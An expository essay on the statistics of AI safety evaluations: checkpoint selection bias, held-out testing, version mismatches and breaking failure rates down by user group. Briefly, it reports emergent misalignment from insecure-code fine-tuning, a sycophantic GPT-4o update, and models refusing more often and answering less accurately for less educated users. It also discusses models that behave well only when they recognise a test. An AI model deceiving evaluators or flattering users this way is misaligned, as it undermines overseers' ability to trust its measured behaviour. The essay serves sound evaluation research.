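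Testing DeepSeek-V3.1 only at step 8 would have shown no significant misalignment, while testing it only at step 40 would have shown a large effect. Each result would have been correct for its checkpoint, but an average over the run would have indicated moderate misalignment, which the model may not have had at any point.

The difference between seeds is harder to interpret. Qwen3-235B lost its clean result after step 24 with one seed and after step 12 with the other, so a stopping point that works for one run may be too late for the next. But a significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with another doesn't mean that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the insecure-code version scored 1.34 points lower with one seed (p = 0.205) and 2.29 points lower with the other (p = 0.010). Those p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points, so the difference between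 the two results, 0.95 points, is smaller than its own standard error of about 1.4. This model's misalignment may look "inconsistent" only because the test was too noisy.

The same problem affects the checkpoints that the paper calls safe, because "safe" only means p ≥ 0.05. The 1.34-point drop counted as safe, while a 1.02-point drop in Qwen3-235B counted as misalignment because it was measured more precisely. Searching backwards for the first non-significant result also favours checkpoints that passed by luck. In a partial check with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 degraded about as much as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

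The pattern also depends on what the model learns and on what the evaluators measure. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no checkpoint both had 90% of the task skill and passed the sentence test. In the experiments with code, seven runs failed the sentence test, but 13 became significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In two of the 13, accuracy fell almost from the start.

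The score that training tries to raise can hide a decline in accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose accuracy on separate questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, although its training score had risen to about 0.50 by then. The training had rewarded good search habits even when the answer was wrong, so the agent raised its score without getting more answers right.

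### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 5%. Evaluators test each one on 400 prompts, and the errors are independent. The standard error of each result is about 1.1 points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best-scoring checkpoint will typically show a failure rate of about 3.3%. A fresh test of that checkpoint will give about 5%. The gap comes from selecting the lowest of ten results, and it appears even when every test is sound and nobody cheats.

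The effect grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the size of the test:

| Equally safe checkpoints (true rate 5%) | Typical best result, 400 prompts each | Typical best result, 1,600 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The confidence interval doesn't account for picking the checkpoint with the lowest result. The 95% Wilson interval lies entirely below the true rate of 5% about one time in fifty for a checkpoint chosen in advance, but about one time in six for the best of ten.

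Real checkpoints do differ somewhat, so choosing the best one has a point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the winner's apparent lead is luck. On a fresh set of test items, it is

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten), and $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. With ten equally safe checkpoints, $h^2$ is zero and the whole lead is luck. Suppose instead that the true failure rates also have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so that $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ is about 1.5. The checkpoint with the best score will have a measured failure rate of about 2.6% and a true rate of about 3.8%. Choosing it lowers the true failure rate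 by 1.2 points, but the reported score overstates the improvement by another 1.2.

The 3.3% in the example assumes independent errors, but checkpoints usually answer the same prompts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that automatically chooses among machine-learning models, points out that an error shared by all candidates doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the 400 prompts happen to be easy, every checkpoint looks better and the ranking stays the same. If half of the variance in the example were shared, the best of ten would typically lead by 1.2 points instead of 1.7. The shared error still affects the reported failure rate and belongs in its standard error.

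### How far peaks fall on a second test

For a while, Verma compared checkpoints of his search agent on about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and 41.7% on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, drops of about 11 and 7 points. The standard error with 36 questions is around 8 points, and drops of this size are expected after picking the highest score from a noisy series. The agent version that had looked best was still the best of its family, but the order of neighbouring checkpoints changed.

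*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found the same thing when choosing between versions of a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the researchers chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they measured them again. The paper also describes a series in which a lucky result became the standard for later candidates, and the researchers rejected eight in a row that scored within noise of it. The equivalent in safety testing is a baseline checkpoint with a luckily low failure rate, which makes every new checkpoint look worse by comparison.

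A gap between a run's best and last checkpoints can reflect both luck and a real decline in performance. In *BiGym 2.0*, the best checkpoint of a run beat the average of its last five by 5.5 points for one method and 13.6 for another, averaged over nine tasks. With about 20 checkpoints and 100 attempts at each, luck alone could produce a lead of up to about 9 points. But luck couldn't explain the result for closing a dishwasher, where one method's runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%.

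### Whether choosing is worth the trouble

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked how much a developer gains by choosing a checkpoint instead of keeping the last one. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters in 75 runs, mostly on maths, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint of a run was 3.5 points, which suggests that a good choice could improve the score.

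Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy barely improved on using the last one. On 60 of the maths runs, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 validation questions, then tested it on separate questions. On average it beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, the gain was 0.09 points (−0.06 to 0.22). Choosing by validation loss, which is common, gave a checkpoint 0.70 points worse than the last one on the maths runs. Someone with a few hundred validation questions therefore could not have used most of the observed 3.5-point gap between checkpoints to improve on the last one, either because the gap was noise or because the bad checkpoints were early ones that nobody would have released.

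Always keeping the last checkpoint also avoids a selection effect, provided the developer fixed the length of the run beforehand. But it's a poor rule if further training makes the model less safe, as in the insecure-code runs, where the last checkpoint was the misaligned one. Developers who expect such a trend have a good reason to choose a checkpoint instead, but they can't report the score they used to choose it.

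### A separate test, used once

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of prompts and report its result on another. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints on 150 development examples, chose the one from step 100, and only then ran the final test on 945 other examples. In the example with ten checkpoints, making the choice takes 4,000 answers, and testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts takes 400 more.

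If there are no more prompts, the evaluators can split the ones they have, ranking the models on one half and scoring the winner on the other, which gives an unbiased score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the inflated scores of leaderboard winners, uses this method as its reference. Splitting 400 prompts raises the standard error of the reported rate from 1.1 to 1.5 points. The paper tests an alternative that keeps all the tasks together and estimates the winner's bias by resampling them thousands of times. In simulations, this correction removed most but not all of the bias.

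Choosing a checkpoint on the test set doesn't always inflate its score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which trains models to describe their own hidden behaviours, used the same 100 prompts to pick a checkpoint and to report the results. The researchers split the prompts at random 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. They reported the checkpoint chosen most often, with its score on all 100 prompts. In every setting, the held-out score was within 0.003 of the reported one. A likely reason is that selection inflates the score little when one checkpoint is clearly ahead or when all the checkpoints are good on the same prompts. This check needs no new model answers, so a developer can run it even after reporting a selected score.

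A held-out test loses its value once its result has changed a decision. If the chosen checkpoint does badly on the 400 held-out prompts and the developer picks another, those prompts have become part of the selection process, so the next checkpoint needs to be tested on new ones.

### Testing many snapshots during training

Anthropic tests models while they are still being trained. For Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, it ran the same evaluations on many snapshots, and the system card drew on those results. Early snapshots can reveal a trend. For dangerous capabilities, there is a case for reporting the highest score of any snapshot, since the aim is to avoid underestimating the model.

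Soon after the Claude 4 system card appeared, a critic objected to this practice. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the tests and then releases it, the critic argued, the released model is certain to pass, so passing proves little. The model could be well aligned, but it could also have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or be hiding its real tendencies because it recognises a test. It could also be the first checkpoint to pass by luck, and still often fail other tests of the same kind.

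Testing more checkpoints makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If every checkpoint has a true failure rate one standard error above the developer's limit, each has about a 16% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The reasoning in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* implies that a checkpoint that passes this way has a measured failure rate about 1.5 standard errors below its true rate, on average.

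Researchers who co-wrote the alignment assessment replied that they hadn't worked this way. They hadn't trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests, and much of their evidence came from red-teaming that changed as they learned more. When training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, they gave more weight to others. They conceded that they hadn't reserved any evaluation until the end, and that a developer could also keep adjusting a model until red-teamers stopped finding problems. They also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. In their view, Claude Opus 4 was safe to release because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

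They argued that testing many snapshots helped, because a model that was learning to deceive its testers would probably have slipped up at some stage, and tests of early snapshots gave them more chances to notice. This argument is reasonable for a model that isn't yet good at deception, but weaker for a more capable one.

The authors also accepted that the critic's description was accurate for some behaviours, and this is their most important concession for ordinary failure rates. Their example was training the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour a refusal test measures. A separate test, used only once, would deal with checkpoints that scored well by luck. New kinds of request, unlike those in the earlier tests, would help to find a model that has learned only the familiar cases. Neither would expose a model that recognises tests and behaves differently outside them.

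### When the tested version is not the released one

A product name can cover more than one set of weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated cyberattack with two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One completed it in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, and the 95% Wilson intervals for the success rates are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show whether the checkpoints differ. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, it would take about 40 runs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until more runs are done, a report that says Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs needs to name the checkpoint, because another checkpoint with the same product name succeeded in 3 of 10.

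Developers sometimes deliberately test a different version of a model from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its new model Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat answers. The high ranking was a real result for that version, but the weights that Meta released for public download were different.

A developer can also change the weights behind a model's name after the model has been tested. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A test for this behaviour a month earlier would have given a valid result, but for weights that people stopped using when the update was released.

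Developers can lose track of their own checkpoints. Verma tested what he believed to be one checkpoint twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The gap is too large to be sampling noise. He lists possible causes, including different test files, a different way of extracting the answers, a changed search system, and weights loaded from different folders. He has not resolved the discrepancy and makes no claim that depends on either score. Logging a hash of the weight files (a short code that changes if the files do) for each test would have shown whether both used the same model.

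## Breaking results down by user group

Even when a report correctly identifies the single checkpoint it tested, the failure rate is an average over all users. A small group can have a much higher failure rate without noticeably raising that average.

Suppose people in crisis account for 3% of a model's conversations, and the model fails in 12% of those conversations but only 2% of conversations overall. The failure rate for everyone else is then about 1.7%, and people in crisis account for 18% of all failures. If their failure rate doubled to 24%, the overall rate would rise only to about 2.4%. With 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the overall rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the evaluators couldn't tell this rise from noise.

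Looking at the group separately in the same test doesn't help much, because only about 30 of the 1,000 conversations come from the group. If 4 of the 30 fail, the estimate is 13%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 31%, so the true rate could be anywhere from twice to fifteen times the average.

To estimate a rate $p$ to within $d$ with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.12 \times 0.88}{0.03^2} \approx 450$$

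conversations from the group, if $p$ is 12% and $d$ is 3 points. A purely random sample would need 15,000 conversations to contain that many.

### Stratified sampling and reweighting

In stratified sampling, the evaluators decide how many conversations to draw from each group instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose they draw 450 from the group and 1,000 from everyone else, and find 54 and 17 failures. Adding these up gives 71 failures in 1,450 conversations, or 4.9%. That is far too high for an overall rate, because the group makes up 31% of the sample but 3% of the traffic. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each group's rate $\hat p_g$ by its real share of the traffic, $W_g$:

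$$\hat p = \sum_g W_g\,\hat p_g, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g}}$$

The estimated overall rate is 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.40 points. A random sample of 1,450 would have given a standard error of 0.37 points, so the overall estimate is only slightly less precise, while the estimate for the group is much better.

The weights come from outside the test, and any error in them affects the overall rate. If the group's real share were 6%, the overall rate would be 2.3%. The 450 conversations should also come from many different people. If some people contribute several, the standard error should be clustered by user.

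Nobody records whether a user is in crisis, so evaluators may have to find the group with a classifier, whose errors make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the group's conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Because the group is so small, only 36% of the flagged conversations belong to it. The failure rate among flagged conversations would be about 5.4%, less than half of the true 12%. Evaluators can avoid this by checking a sample of flagged conversations by hand and counting only those that belong to the group.

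### Many groups and small groups

If a model is equally safe for 20 user groups, a developer who compares each group with the average at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Several standard corrections reduce this risk.

- Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Only the first group passes the threshold of 0.01.
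- Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Two groups pass. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, as Bonferroni's does, but misses fewer real differences.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction looks for the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/5$, and flags the first $k$ groups. Four pass. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%.

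Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for a first screening of safety results, because missing a badly served group is worse than checking a group unnecessarily. The flagged groups then need a test on new conversations, because picking the worst group tends to overstate its failure rate, just as picking the best checkpoint tends to overstate its performance. If 20 groups each have a true failure rate of 5% and 100 conversations, the highest observed rate will typically be about 9%.

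Partial pooling is a way to steady the estimates for small groups. It moves each group's rate towards the overall rate $\bar p$, and moves it further when the group's own data are weak:

$$\tilde p_g = w_g\,\hat p_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar p, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_g^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates. If $\tau$ is 3 points, the group with 4 failures in 30 conversations has a weight $w_g$ of 0.19, and its estimate falls from 13% to about 4%. With 54 failures in 450 conversations, the weight is 0.79 and the estimate falls from 12% to 9.9%.

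Partial pooling reduces the average error over many groups, but in this example the group's true rate is 12%, and the pooled estimate from 30 conversations makes a serious problem look mild. The formula assumes that the group is one of many similar ones, which is reasonable for one language out of forty but much less so for people in crisis. A report that uses pooled estimates should print the raw counts next to them. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a maths benchmark, takes a simpler approach and gives the accuracy of 48 models in each language with a Wilson interval. A score of 97.0% on the original questions has an interval of 91.5% to 99.0%, so readers can see that a two-point gap between languages means little there.

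Combining traits makes the groups even smaller. For this reason, Hu and colleagues left combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 out of their work on simulated survey answers, even though they had five large surveys.

### Three reasons for a gap

A difference between two groups' failure rates can have at least three causes, and each needs a different test and remedy.

| Reason for the gap | How to test for it | What would reduce it |
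|---|---|---|
| The model answers the same request differently | Send identical requests and change only the signs of who is asking | Changing the model's behaviour towards that group |
| The groups ask about different things | Compare the groups within each topic | Improving the answers on the risky topics |
| The groups judge the same answer differently | Ask people from each group to rate the same answers | Deciding whose standard the evaluation should use |

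Variation across user groups is the easiest of the three to overlook, because most evaluations reduce all the ratings to one label. *DICES Dataset* (2023) preserves the disagreement by collecting safety ratings of each chatbot conversation from many raters and recording how the votes split by race or ethnicity, age and gender. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes this approach as treating differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias.

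Suppose 60% of younger raters and 30% of older raters call an answer unsafe. In a panel with equal numbers of both, 45% of the votes are for "unsafe", so the majority label is "safe". If 80% of the panel is young, 54% of the votes are for "unsafe" and the majority label becomes "unsafe", even though the model and its users haven't changed. An automated judge calibrated on one of these panels will apply that panel's standard to everyone.

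### Identical requests from different users

Evaluators usually test for the first kind of gap by keeping the question fixed and adding information about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science questions, with and without a short user biography before each question. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a user with little education or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not significant. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits, so combinations of traits are worth checking even though the samples are small.

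Claude 3 Opus also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. A test that counts only unsafe answers would miss this, and might even make the model look safer for that group. Evaluators who break down failure rates by group therefore also need to break down refusals of harmless questions.

Real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and a language model wrote most of the biographies in the study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature and may exaggerate the effect. The three models tested are also from 2024.

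OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used a much weaker cue, the user's first name. The researchers replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different names and found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. To measure harmful stereotypes, they counted pairs of answers that fit a gender stereotype and subtracted pairs that reversed it, because random sampling alone would produce both about equally often. The resulting rate was below 0.1% across random English prompts. But for story writing it was above 2% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the average over tasks hid a problem with one task, just as an average over users can hide a problem with one group. A language model rated the answers, and it agreed with human raters more on gender than on race.

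The two results don't contradict each other, since a first name reveals much less about a person than a biography does. It also leaves out how people write, as Eloundou and colleagues point out. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested the effect of writing directly in *Lost in Translation*. They made 190,911 variants of real writing requests at different levels of English and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror weaknesses in vocabulary and structure. The overall quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests, without the writer having to state where they came from.

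The cue used to convey a user's trait can reverse the sign of a gap between groups. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several ways of conveying the same trait. On one of its datasets, AITA, the difference in mean result between users aged 35–54 and users aged 55 or over was +0.009 when the user's message stated the age and −0.019 when a chat history conveyed it. Both differences are statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs, but they are small, like most of the paper's differences by age. Anyone claiming that a model treats older people worse therefore has to specify how their age was conveyed to the model.

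Equal averages can also hide differences on individual questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no detectable gap in accuracy between Persian and English versions of engineering questions, and for three of four models it could rule out a gap of more than 5 points. Yet up to a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong when the language changed. The models answered each question only once per language, so an unknown share of these switches is ordinary retest noise. Asking each question twice in Persian would have shown how often answers switch without a change of language.

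### Real health conversations in four countries

Tests that use identical requests for every group can't reveal gaps that arise because groups ask about different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an extreme example from the studies it reviews, in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A model could answer each question equally well for American and Ethiopian users and still serve Ethiopians far worse if each group mostly asks about its own culture.

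For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories and state their age and gender. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health, and these came from 754 users. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). They gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and counted it as high-risk if that score was 3 or below.

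By this measure, 20.6% to 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Questions about a medical condition and its care were high-risk in 39.8% to 47.7% of cases, compared with 7.9% to 11.9% for requests for general health information. Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, was 0.26 to 0.36 for topic and at most 0.12 for age. In India, Brazil and Pakistan, the researchers could not distinguish the rates for men and women.

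High-risk rates can vary a lot by topic but little by demographic group because the groups ask about fairly similar things. In Brazil, symptom questions made up 20.0% of women's health conversations and 12.9% of men's. If 40% of symptom questions and 15% of all other conversations were high-risk, the overall rates would be 20.0% for women and 18.2% for men, a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

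Nigeria is the exception, with 27.7% of women's conversations high-risk compared with 10.0% of men's. These figures imply that women contributed about 60% of the Nigerian conversations, so reweighting to equal numbers would lower the national rate from 20.6% to 18.9%. The gap might come from the topics women and men raised, from how ChatGPT answered, or from a few heavy users. The 159 Nigerian users had a median of 6 health conversations each but an average of almost 19, so some people contributed far more conversations than others. Comparing women and men within each topic, clustered by user, would help separate these explanations.

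The rates describe paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site and average over three years of ChatGPT models. They also depend on one automated judge. An author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but that check can't show how many dangerous answers the judge missed.

### Rates per conversation and per user

Although only about one health conversation in five was high-risk, between 51.6% and 61.7% of the users had at least one. The reason is repeated exposure. If each conversation independently has a probability $p$ of being high-risk, a user with $m$ conversations has at least one with probability

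$$1-(1-p)^m$$

which is 67% for $p$ = 20% and $m$ = 5. The real shares are lower than this formula gives when every user has the median number of conversations:

| Country | High-risk conversations | Median health conversations per user | Users with at least one, by the formula | Users with at least one, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 4 | 62% | 58.3% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 6 | 75% | 51.6% |
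| Brazil | 22.3% | 7 | 83% | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 5 | 78% | 61.7% |

One reason is that many users had only one or two health conversations. Another is probably that high-risk conversations cluster in people who keep asking about their own illness. Similarly, the more answers a conversation contains, the more likely it is that at least one will score low.

A third rate is the average of each user's own failure rate. Suppose one user has a single conversation, which fails, and another has nine, all safe. The failure rate per conversation is 10%, but the average of the two users' rates is 50%. The rate per conversation suits claims about the amount of harmful output, while the share of users affected suits claims about how many people encounter it. A report that gives this share has to state the period it covers, because the share can only grow with time.

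### The same answer can be riskier for one person than another

Advice to fast may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the judge score 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those previously rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. Fitness coaching had seemed one of the safer topics, but with the profiles, the judge rated 54.8% to 68.0% of those conversations high-risk.

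After adjustment for topic and the first score, conversations of users aged 36 or over were also 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those of users aged 18 to 25. The researchers attribute this to the greater number of illnesses and medicines in older users' profiles, not to ChatGPT treating them differently. So the link between age and risk was weak in the first analysis partly because every answer was judged as if the same average person had asked.

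Some of the increase may come from the scoring instructions. Under them, the judge had to look for vulnerabilities in the profile and could deduct a point for very vulnerable users. The average drop was only 0.58 to 0.73 points on the 1–7 scale, but 12.5% to 14.9% of conversations lost three points or more, which the one-point rule can't explain by itself. Scoring the same answers with another user's profile would show how much any profile lowers the score.

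### Simulated users

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary use, and volunteers may not donate their worst conversations, so many evaluators use a language model to play the user.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. It expanded 106 scenarios written by clinicians into 983 variants, in which the teenager discloses more or less, accepts or declines help, or pushes back when the chatbot sets a limit. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager in 32,555 conversations, and another model graded the chatbots on 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. This fell to 24.9% when a system prompt (standing instructions to the chatbot) stated the user's age range and asked for extra care. With that prompt, the failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate for responding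 to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

For the 43.3% figure, a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of that scenario's branches. The figure therefore grows with the number of branches, like a rate per user, and isn't the chance that a teenager's conversation goes wrong. In the comparison between accepting and declining help, the failure rates without the extra prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%. The test has no adult scenarios, so it doesn't show that chatbots serve teenagers worse than adults.

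Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how chatbots respond to users in a suicidal crisis. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations with simulated users, covering six personas, two stages of crisis and eight chatbot configurations. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps had the higher average for every persona at both stages.

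The kind of harm varied by persona. For example, reserved men received more shaming answers, while bereaved elderly people received more answers that drew them away from human contact. These details are much less certain, because each combination of persona, stage and chatbot has only 10 conversations. If 5 of the 10 were harmful, the Wilson interval would be 24% to 76%. More conversations wouldn't settle whether age is the cause, because the single elderly persona also differs from the others in family, health and way of speaking. A claim about elderly users needs evidence from many elderly personas, just as a claim about a training recipe needs evidence from many runs.

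Simulated users may also imitate real people poorly. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers in surveys and experiments. The best model scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is as good as assuming that all answers are equally common and 100 is perfect. Asking models to imitate a specific group lowered the score by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The drops are probably smaller on other questions, because the researchers picked those on which groups differ most. Predicting multiple-choice answers is also a different task from playing a distressed teenager, and newer models may do it better. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked it.

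Real and simulated conversations are most useful together. Simulation can estimate how often a chatbot fails in a rare situation, and real traffic can show how often that situation occurs. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 contained hints of suicide risk and the chatbot failed in half of those, they would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) instead combines real questions from an eating-disorder forum with invented biographies that vary the user's weight, vulnerability, gender and race.

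### Group gaps across training runs

D'Amour and colleagues' results on skin-condition models suggest that a performance gap between groups may not recur in the next training run. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) found that these gaps vary strongly from run to run because training is most volatile for groups with little data. The order of the training data was the main cause of this variation in their neural networks. By changing the order in a single pass through the data, they could shift accuracy between groups with hardly any effect on overall performance.

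A small group's results can vary a lot between runs even when the overall results are stable. If a group with 3% of the traffic had a failure rate of 12% in one run and 5% in the next, that drop would change the overall rate by only about 0.2 points.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied whether compressing audio harms some groups of speakers in speech recognition. It adapted a speech model six times with different seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from a single run. In 23 of 30 comparisons, the seed caused more variation than compression did. A researcher with one run per setting could easily have blamed compression for a gap that came from the seed.

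Some measures vary less across seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures bias from a model's internal activations, and its results had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three fine-tuning seeds. This shows stability inside the model, but its answers to users could still vary.

A developer who claims that a training recipe treats user groups equally needs to measure the gap between groups in several training runs and report every result. Reporting only the run with the smallest gap would introduce another selection effect.

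### What an average over real traffic can show

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of safety test. One uses deliberately difficult prompts, so its error rates don't represent ordinary use. For the other, OpenAI took deidentified conversations typical of recent traffic to the previous model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. From these labels, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs don't violate the harassment policy, before any other safeguards act.

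This estimate is production-weighted, meaning each kind of request counts as often as it occurs in real use. It suits questions such as whether a new model will produce much more disallowed content in total, and OpenAI uses it mainly to look for such increases. The company warns that traffic changes over time and that it can't fully reconstruct the original context of each conversation.

The estimate describes types of violation, not user groups. An average this low is fairly reassuring about large groups but almost uninformative about small ones, such as people in a rare situation. A failure rate of 0.0466% is about one output in 2,100. If a group receives a share $W$ of the outputs, its failure rate can be at most 0.0466% divided by $W$, which would happen if every violation fell on that group. The limit is 1.6% for a group with 3% of the outputs and 47% for a group with 0.1%.

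Estimating a rate as low as 0.0466% to within a tenth of its value takes about 820,000 randomly chosen outputs, and a breakdown by user group would need that many for each group with the same rate. Difficult prompts produce more failures, so a test that uses them needs far fewer conversations. OpenAI's system card describes a test of gender bias by first name that uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI considers about ten times harder than normal traffic. OpenAI divides the result by 10 to get the reported score. This crude reweighting assumes the same factor for every kind of request, so it would be wrong for any task on which the factor is really 3 or 30.

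### Objections on privacy and stereotyping

Reporting results by group requires knowing who belongs to each group, and information about health, age and religion is sensitive. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that safety checks based on user profiles involve reading and keeping more personal information. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

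This is a serious argument against profiling all users, but a group evaluation needs much less personal data. A few hundred consenting volunteers can state their own traits, and a survey can estimate the group's share of the population. In the health study, software on the participants' own computers removed names and email addresses before upload. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to analyze private chats at scale. They published only aggregate results and took their examples from public datasets. Because of these privacy protections, outsiders can't reproduce the exact numbers.

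The second objection is that sorting people into groups encourages the stereotyping it is meant to detect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) argues that when models guess users' backgrounds, they reduce people to "feature vectors" and can make existing biases worse. Evaluators do something similar when they guess ethnicity from a name or invent a biography for an uneducated villager. They can avoid guessing by using self-reported traits. Published results can still mislead readers who attribute a high failure rate to the group rather than to the model or the mix of topics.

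When the situation predicts failures better than the trait does, the report can break results down by situation. In the health study, that would mean a breakdown by topic, which needs no personal data beyond the conversation. But that breakdown would have missed the gap between men and women in Nigeria and the age gradient that appeared once the judge had the users' histories. Traits such as language and age are therefore still worth testing on a sample of users who consent.

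Telling a chatbot which group a user belongs to can also protect that user. In *SAFE-Teen*, every chatbot failed less often when the prompt stated the user's age. That prompt also contained detailed safety instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of stating the age. If the instructions alone work just as well, a developer could apply them to everyone without asking users their age.

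## Combining the sources of variation into one interval

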